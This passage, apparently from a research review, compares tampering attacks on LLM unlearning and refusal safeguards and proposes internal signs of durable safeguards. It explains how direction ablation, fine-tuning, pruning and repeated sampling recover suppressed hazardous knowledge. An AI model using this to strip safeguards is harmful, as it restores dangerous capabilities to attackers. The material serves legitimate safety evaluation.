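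A dense model can also be about as robust as a selective one. In a separate experiment on the one-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues tested a different NPO checkpoint from the one in the main comparison. The same attack raised this checkpoint's extraction strength by only 0.052, compared with 0.300 for the earlier NPO checkpoint and 0.058 for FRP. Because NPO changes the weights densely, the new checkpoint would very probably have scored near zero on FRAG and looked fragile.

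A cruder predictor is how much general ability a model had lost before the attack. Models that had lost more tended to recover less, with a correlation of about 0.5 at both sizes. This correlation nearly disappears without FRP, which was robust but had also damaged its models. The published −0.74 would clearly be better than the correlation that remains without FRP, and −0.3 would be only modestly better.

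The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' activation measure gave a correlation of −0.92 on 15 checkpoints of the smaller model. They tried four other ways of measuring importance on the same checkpoints, and the correlations ranged from +0.57 to −0.84, two of them with the wrong sign. If they chose the activation measure after seeing these results, the −0.92 is partly due to that selection. A test on new methods without changing the formula would remove this worry.

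FRAG takes 25 seconds for the one-billion-parameter model, whereas the shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour. For the 14-billion-parameter model, FRAG takes about four minutes and the attack takes more than an hour. Most developers can spare an hour before a release, so speed alone is a weak reason to replace the attack at that stage. The speed would be more valuable during training, when a developer might want to score hundreds of checkpoints.

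Chen and colleagues also tried linear mode connectivity on language models. None of the 42 checkpoints from the dense methods and FRP had a barrier between it and the original model. In a sense this result is correct, because longer training broke every method they tracked beyond one pass. After ten passes, extraction strength reached 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. A model that had never seen the forgotten text also rose to 0.365, so ten passes teach some of the material. But the measure can't rank models when it is zero for almost all of them. Only the older pruning method produced barriers, and it resisted the attack less well than FRP, which had none.

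### Forecasting one attack from another

A developer can also run some attacks and use the results to predict how well others will work. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and added one public TAR model. They then ran the same 11 attacks on every model. Six were tampering attacks: three kinds of fine-tuning on biology or ordinary text, pruning, and two that perturb the model's inputs or activations. Every attack used one perturbation or edit for all questions, so it could not force the right answer to each question separately.

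The results formed a table of 65 models by 11 attacks. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation, so three numbers come close to describing a model's resistance to all 11 attacks. If the attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain about 27%. Che and colleagues take the 89% figure as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

That may be right, but the analysis centres each attack's results without putting the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large effects dominate it. Fine-tuning on biology texts often raised scores by 30 points or more, while many prompt attacks raised them by only a few. A few components would then explain most of the variation even if the weaker attacks had little in common. The first component mainly separated the two strongest fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

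The success of pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text and the perturbation attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks, so these methods help to rank models. Fine-tuning on biology texts gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would do. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of Che and colleagues' team could not see. Fine-tuning on biology texts matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models, and the success of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with theirs, though less strongly.

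The upper estimate from tampering is safe but often far too high. Representation rerouting trains a model's activations on hazardous text to point away from their original directions. With this method, the best prompt attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. For ELM, prompts reached 38% and tampering 71%. A developer who looked only at the tampering results would see that the two models are about equally vulnerable to tampering, but not that prompts work much better on ELM.

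Che and colleagues also fitted linear models that predicted the worst prompt attack from four other attacks. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, raising the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%. Some of this gain could come from picking the best four from a larger pool. The 65 models are also far from independent, because eight checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, so Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

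They repeated the comparison on nine models, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning still tended to outperform the prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to establish whether the results of the two kinds of attack were correlated.

Unlike a score such as FRAG, forecasting from attacks doesn't require a theory of how the safeguard works. Any weakness that the attacks can reach shows up in the results. The method also doesn't need the original model for comparison, whereas FRAG does. But it extrapolates from attacks already in the set, so it may miss a safeguard's weakness to a quite different attack.

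RMU seems to be such a case. In Che and colleagues' results, tampering raised the best RMU model to 57%, a lower figure than for any other safeguard except TAR, so RMU looks comparatively resistant. But the six tampering attacks did not include direction ablation, and on Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues had restored the whole biology score by ablating three directions. The base models differ, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests why a developer might look inside a model even after running a standard set of attacks, since RMU's shifted activations pointed to an attack that this set did not contain.

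### Predicting whether forgetting is reversible

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried to tell from a model's activations whether it could recover unlearned material at all. They trained Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to unlearn batches of scientific abstracts and computer code, sometimes in 100 successive rounds. Then they briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten material, on retained material or on unrelated text. For each model they recorded whether unlearning had also ruined ordinary performance and whether fine-tuning restored the forgotten material.

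A model badly damaged by unlearning can look as if it has forgotten permanently. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten texts had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on retained texts from 65.5% to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on the forgotten texts restored these accuracies to 80.0% and 65.0%. Adversarial prompts, worked examples in the prompt, and quantisation all failed to recover knowledge from models in this condition. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which can reverse unlearning in some models by rounding away small changes to the weights. An evaluator who relied only on these three methods would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

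Accuracy after unlearning is also not enough to predict how much accuracy fine-tuning will restore. Another method trained the model on random labels, and accuracy on the forgotten texts fell to 0.1% at one learning rate and 0.0% at a rate six times as high. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 80.8% for the model trained at the lower rate and 4.3% for the model trained at the higher rate.

Xu and colleagues therefore measured how far the activations had drifted. At each layer they found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, and located the original and unlearned models on that plane. The mean PCA distance is the gap between the two locations, averaged over layers. For gradient ascent at three learning rates, it gave the following results:

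| Learning rate | Forgotten-text accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance before relearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

The measure clearly identifies the unrecoverable model before relearning. But the learning rate, which the developer already knows, identifies the same model, and three settings of one method are a weak test. It would be more convincing if the distance could distinguish models that recover from those that don't when all were trained at the same learning rate.

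Another experiment shows how much the forecast depends on the attacker's data. Xu and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a method that updates only influential weights, which produced a distance of 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the middle row, where accuracy recovered fully. This time they fine-tuned on half of the retained texts instead of the forgotten ones, and accuracy on the forgotten texts rose only from 37.8% to 46.9%. The methods also differed, so the data may not account for the whole gap in recovery, but Xu and colleagues say that the measure predicts recovery only when the amount and source of the relearning data are fixed. Developers can fix both in a test, but they cannot control what data an attacker uses.

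They are right to be cautious in calling this second result seemingly irreversible. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance. The model had also lost 9.6 of its 65.5 points on retained texts, a considerable side effect of the forgetting.

The shape of the loss around a model's weights is a less direct sign than its activations, which at least show what the model does with a text. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give reasons to be careful with it. Siddiqui and colleagues had studied the path from an original model to an unlearned one. Cheng and Amiri mainly studied straight and curved paths between two unlearned models. They found that many pairs were connected, meaning that both forgetting and retained performance stay roughly constant along the path.

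Models on the same path can still differ in other respects. Along the path between two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU, the scores for forgetting and retention barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. This measure indicates whether an outsider could tell that the articles had been in the training data, and values near zero are best. Developers therefore cannot assume that two models leak equally little just because they are connected. They probably cannot assume that connected models resist tampering equally well either, although privacy leakage is not a measure of relearning.

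Barriers were also lower in larger models. When the forget set was 1% of the data, the largest barrier averaged 18.1 points for one-billion-parameter models and 7.5 for eight-billion-parameter ones. With a forget set of 10%, the averages were 2.9 and 0.0. Cheng and Amiri add that the smoother paths accompanied worse unlearning. A threshold set on small models would therefore mean something different on large ones.

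### A possible test bed for refusal safeguards

Nearly all of these comparisons concern unlearning. The results of *TamperBench* could serve as a larger test for refusal. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on their 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings of each attack on each model, for a total of 7,560 attempts. A researcher could measure the internals of the same models without seeing the results, record a forecast for each model, and then compare the forecasts with the results.

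Every model broke badly under at least one attack, so the worst results differ little between models and would be a poor target for forecasting. The average over malicious attacks is probably a better target, and Hossain and colleagues report it partly as a guide to how much searching an attacker would need to do. Another possible target would be the number of settings that succeed.

The five defended models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a researcher can subtract the original model's weights from each one to see which weights the defence changed. FRAG would need adapting because refusal training has no forgotten text. Harmful and harmless requests might replace the forgotten and retained text, but the score might not keep the same meaning.

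The forecast should also cover model families that weren't used to design the measure. Hossain and colleagues compared base models, which have had only their original training, with versions trained further as assistants. The further training seemed to make models more resistant to tampering in one of the two families, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and less resistant in the other, so a measure tuned on one family could easily rank the other's models in reverse order.

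## What a durable safeguard might look like inside

A score such as FRAG can rank safeguards correctly even if the property it measures does nothing to protect them. The strongest test of a diagnosis is to fix the suspected weakness and attack the safeguard again. If the diagnosis is right, the new safeguard should resist attacks better than both the old one and a control that gets as much extra training aimed at something else. The control is needed because almost any extra training can change how often an attack succeeds. Several teams have built defences from findings about model internals, but only some ran such a control.

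### Training a model to survive ablation

Kuo and colleagues traced the failure of TAR and SEAM to their training, which places no constraint on the model after ablation. Their remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART (abliteration is another name for direction ablation). The training program computes a refusal direction at every layer of the current model, ablates each layer in turn, and picks the edited copy that finds harmful replies easiest to predict. If θ is the current model and θ′ that copy, ART minimises

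−log(loss of θ′ on harmful replies) + 2 · (loss of θ on preferred replies).

The first term falls as harmful replies become less likely after ablation. Like TAR, ART computes this term's gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

The table gives attack success on BeaverTails. The two models had different judges, so the figures are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Existing safeguard | Ablation, without and with ART | Fine-tuning, without and with ART |
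|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | Ordinary refusal training | 93%, 49% | – |
| Gemma 1B | SEAM | 80%, 64% | – |
| Gemma 1B | TAR | 76%, 55% | – |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 99%, 65% | 77%, 77% |
| Llama 8B | SEAM | 98%, 78% | 73%, 74% |
| Llama 8B | TAR | 83%, 67% | 50%, 43% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of 10% to 20%, but the reductions on Gemma range from 3 to 44 points across ablation, prefilling and the two combined. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, which is consistent with the view that ablation and fine-tuning exploit separate weaknesses. Even with the best combination of defenses, ablation still worked on about two thirds of harmful requests.

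How much ability the models lose is only partly known. With ART alone, the Gemma model refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. Adding ART to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%. The quality of replies to everyday instructions changed little, but Kuo and colleagues report no exam scores for these models.

The result is a limited test of the diagnosis for two reasons. Both the training and the test ablated one layer at a time, so full ablation might still remove refusal, as it might for TAR. ART also trains the model away from harmful replies, which could lower attack success even without a simulated ablation. There was no control that used the same training with the ablation switched off.

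### Making the answers unreliable

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, ran this kind of control on a harmless behaviour. He trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to write a marker string in reply to certain prompts, one under a simulated ablation and the other in its normal state, with the same constraints on refusal and ordinary behaviour. On new prompts, the first version wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% after. The second wrote it in 78.31% before and 0.14% after. Training under a simulated attack can therefore tie a behaviour to the attacked state, and a behaviour learned in ordinary training may not carry over to that state at all. This is good support for the idea behind ART, though writing a marker is much simpler than refusing.

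Fool's Gold uses the effect for a different purpose. It assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers once that happens. Under a simulated ablation, the model is trained on hazardous answers in which one critical detail is false, while other loss terms preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary replies. The developer then samples answers from the attacked model and uses DPO to favour those that GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rates fatally flawed over those it rates usable.

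Russinovich set the pass criteria before taking the measurements. One was that at least 40% of answers had to be fatally flawed after a fresh ablation. Seven of eight models passed. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to new hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after an attack. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, was released after he had settled the training recipe and the test set, so its result is closer to a real prediction than most in this field. Its rate was 51%, compared with 10% without the defence.

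The model keeps its hazardous knowledge, and its WMDP scores do not fall. Protection therefore depends on whether an attacker can tell right answers from wrong ones, so attacks on this safeguard are unusually informative. Russinovich ran most of them on Qwen3-14B. Five variants of ablation left over 90% of answers flawed. He also used the judge's verdicts to look for a direction that controlled the false answers, but removing the best candidate did only about nine points better than removing a random direction.

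Fine-tuning on harmless text made the model's answers vaguer but no more accurate. The share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details that the model stated correctly stayed at 16%, compared with about 52% for an undefended model. An evaluator who counted only fatal flaws would have thought that the attack was bringing the knowledge back.

Fine-tuning on another model's unverified hazardous answers did more damage. The share of flawed answers fell to 30% and the share of correct details rose to 38%. An undefended model also ended at 38% after the same training, which suggests the new data supplied most of the recovered details. Russinovich repeated the training with deliberately falsified answers, and the defended model did not improve. Few recovery tests have controls that separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge this well.

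An attacker with no outside information can still sample many answers and combine them by majority vote on each detail. This was tested on only 24 requests per model, with 64 samples per request. It gave a fully usable answer for 2 requests on Qwen3-14B, 6 on a Gemma model and 15 on Qwen3.5-27B, which had passed the test on single answers.

The defence has other limits. It does nothing against prompts that get past refusal without changing the weights, and it is pointless if the original model is public. MMLU scores stayed within measurement noise, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, gave specific wrong values about five points more often on harmless laboratory questions. False answers can themselves be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who use a modified copy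 for innocent reasons may also get false answers stated confidently. Russinovich does not consider the method ready for deployment.

### Putting unlearning where fine-tuning is slow to reverse it

Xiao and colleagues found that relearning quickly reverses changes along an activation's dominant components, so they developed minor component unlearning (MCU). It removes the direction of the mean activation and the top few principal components before computing the unlearning loss, so changing them does not directly improve the loss. Measurements after training confirmed that more of the change had moved to the minor components.

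To test the unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 80% of the forgotten material and measured accuracy on the rest. MLP Breaking, one of the methods in the table, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers to right angles with their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, filters common directions out of the gradients during unlearning. Sharpness-aware training optimizes for weights around which the loss is flat.

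| Method | WMDP-Cyber after relearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and sharpness-aware training | 28.5% | 31.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% and 64.0%. Adding MCU to plain RMU gained about one point, and most of the improvement in the lower rows came from CIR. MCU added three to six points on top of CIR, while MMLU stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. Sharpness-aware training did even better on the cybersecurity questions.

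These gains are small for the size of the test. A fifth of the 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions is about 41 and 29 questions, so a gain of three to six points amounts to one to three questions. The direction of the effect is probably real, because Xiao and colleagues score the probability of the right answer, which reduces the noise somewhat, and they also found gains of varying size on Gemma and Qwen models.

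The results fit the diagnosis itself less well. The comparison with random and middle-ranked components supports it, but when Xiao and colleagues removed the top components but not the mean direction, biology accuracy after relearning rose to 35.4%, worse than with no MCU. Their theorems rank directions by how much activations vary around the mean, so they don't explain why the mean itself matters so much.

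Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack on MCU that trains the model's activations to match those of the original model. They call it strictly stronger than ordinary relearning, but on cybersecurity it brought the MCU model back only to 28.7%, compared with 31.6% for relearning. On biology it reached 28.0%, slightly more than relearning. They left jailbreaks and quantisation for later work, and they do not report an attack using direction ablation.

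Chen and colleagues targeted a different weakness, which is that most unlearning changes weights that ordinary text also uses, so ordinary fine-tuning can change them back. Their forget–retain pruning (FRP) scores each weight by

S = rank(F) − β · rank(R) + λ · rank(|W|),

where F and R are the importance values used in FRAG, β penalises weights that matter for retained text, and λ favours weights large enough for their removal to have an effect. FRP then sets the highest-scoring weights in each row to zero, usually 3% of the feed-forward weights.

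On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on a mixture of forgotten and retained text brought extraction strength to 0.201 for FRP, 0.331 for NPO and 0.742 for RMU. FRP did clearly better than the other two methods, but its score was still well above the 0.071 of a model that had never seen the forgotten text.

The robustness comes with a large loss of ability. On the largest forget set, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward weights gave a combined score for ordinary ability of 0.544 before fine-tuning on retained text, and an extraction strength of 0.219 after it. Deleting 10% lowered these to 0.143 and 0.064. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, which is still far above guessing. After fine-tuning on retained text, accuracy was 41.7% with FRP, while with RMU it rose back from 47.9% to 55.2%. But FRP also lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, a relative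 loss of 15%. Hossain and colleagues would reject an attack that did this much damage.

Weight-space regularisation is a blunter remedy that adds a term to the training loss to control where the weights end up. Siddiqui and colleagues used it to push their image classifiers away from the original weights. The classifiers became more resistant, but their ordinary accuracy also changed, so we can't tell whether the added distance caused the improvement.

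### Leaving the material out of pretraining

All of these methods start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered it out of the pretraining data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on the filtered data resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than the several hundred that other safeguards have survived in outside tests.

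The number of steps depends heavily on the attack, and Rosati and colleagues needed far fewer at a high learning rate. Even thousands of steps take little compute, so the attacker's main difficulty may be getting suitable training text.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language or for narrow scientific topics. They cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems.

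An unlearned model may contain both the knowledge and something that suppresses it, and ablation or pruning can remove the suppressor. If filtering works, a filtered model should contain neither, so subtracting from its activations should recover nothing. Casper and colleagues suggest studying the internals of filtered models to design better training objectives for unlearning. Current objectives use targets, such as random vectors, that have no clear connection with ignorance.

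A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use information that the attacker provides. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model ignorant of biological threats could answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook passage or paper containing the answer. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model's general ability to read and reason, which it needs to be useful. Some unlearning techniques blocked these answers in the released model but did not survive tampering. A developer could train the model to refuse instead, but an attacker can ablate refusal.

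A model's missing knowledge may still hinder an attacker when the model has to find the documents itself. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering and Fool's Gold both depend on what the attacker can get elsewhere, and no change to the weights can remove that dependence.

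### Judging the proposed signs

The research suggests six signs a developer could look for to recognise a durable safeguard without running every possible attack. A developer could also train for each of these signs, which would make it much weaker evidence than if it had appeared on its own.

If removing a single direction restores the behaviour, the safeguard is not durable, so this is worth checking. RMU failed this check, and models with full safety pretraining did better on it than partial versions did. But passing is only weak evidence of durability. No such direction was found in the defended Qwen3-14B, yet outside data and repeated sampling still got correct content out of it. NPO also resisted ablation fairly well, but fine-tuning on unrelated text then restored its whole score. A developer can also deliberately make such a direction hard to find. Russinovich describes a defence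 called decoy direction optimisation, which adds a false signal to activations on harmful prompts so that averaging them finds the wrong direction. When the attacker estimated the direction again, attack success returned to 65%.

Normal activation norms are the weakest of the six signs. An abnormal norm led researchers to the right attack on RMU, so a developer who sees one should be suspicious. But RepNoise had nearly normal norms, and fine-tuning undid it. A developer could also keep norms normal by penalising any change in them during training, and the safeguard could still rotate activations in a way that one ablation might reverse.

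The evidence is better for putting the safeguard in weights that training on the attacker's data does not change. FRP does this, and it held up well against fine-tuning on retained text. However, the protection depends on the data and the length of training, both of which the attacker chooses. FRP models lost most of their resistance after ten passes through a mixture of forgotten and retained text. This approach also doesn't protect against attacks that need no training.

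A developer could also raise the FRAG score without making the safeguard more durable. In the earlier example with two weights, F was (4, 0.25) and R was (0.25, 4). Suppose the safeguard changes only the second weight, by 1. The squared changes are (0, 1) and FRAG is −0.94, which correctly indicates that the edit is easy to reverse. Now suppose the developer also changes the first weight by 10, and this has almost no effect on the network's output. The squared changes become (100, 1) and FRAG rises to 0.93, although the safeguard still depends only on the second weight. An evaluator would have to check which changes produce the forgetting, for example by undoing them one group at a time.

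A durable safeguard might have a loss barrier between the safeguarded model and the original. This idea has some support from image classifiers, where a barrier separated the original from a classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures. In language models, the evidence points the other way. FRP had no barrier, yet it resisted relearning better than the older pruning method, which had one. Barriers are also easy to create without making a model harder to fine-tune. Reordering the neurons in each layer does this, because averaging the old and new weights then combines unrelated neurons, so accuracy will probably collapse along the straight path between the two models. A steep loss around the released weights is no more reliable as a sign of durability, since Rosati and colleagues undid their own SpecDef by adding a few linear layers.

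A safeguard comes closest to the goal of unlearning when the model's internals resemble those of a model never taught the material, but it is hard to decide what has to match. On the three-billion-parameter Llama model, Chen and colleagues measured an extraction strength of 0.054 after RMU, lower than the 0.064 of a model that had never seen the material. After fine-tuning on forgotten and retained text, extraction strength rose to 0.755 for the RMU model and 0.082 for the never-taught model. Matching outputs are therefore almost no evidence of durability, and the failed logit-lens readings of RMU show that activations can be misleading in the same way. A developer could train activations to match a never-taught model's at the layers evaluators usually inspect, and leave the knowledge in the weights before or after those layers.

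This sign would be stronger evidence if the resemblance held on measurements the developer had not trained for and survived interventions such as ablation and brief fine-tuning. Checking for it also requires a reference model. Reference models are easy to produce for small classifiers and for fictitious material, but for hazardous science someone has to pretrain a second language model on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues' models could serve as references for others of the same design.

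Recovery as slow as learning for the first time is the most direct evidence of the six, though it tests behaviour more than internals. Current methods fail this test more clearly than the other five. In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of fine-tuning on the mixture raised extraction strength by 0.007 for the never-taught model, 0.102 for FRP and 0.637 for RMU. A larger gain than the never-taught model's suggests that some of the material was still there.

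A model can be slow to recover knowledge for reasons other than having lost it, such as SpecDef's deformed weights or another change of parameterisation. An evaluator can check for this by also measuring how fast the model learns harmless material that is equally new to it. If that is slow too, the safeguard is probably obstructing training in general, and an attacker who removes the obstruction may find the knowledge intact.
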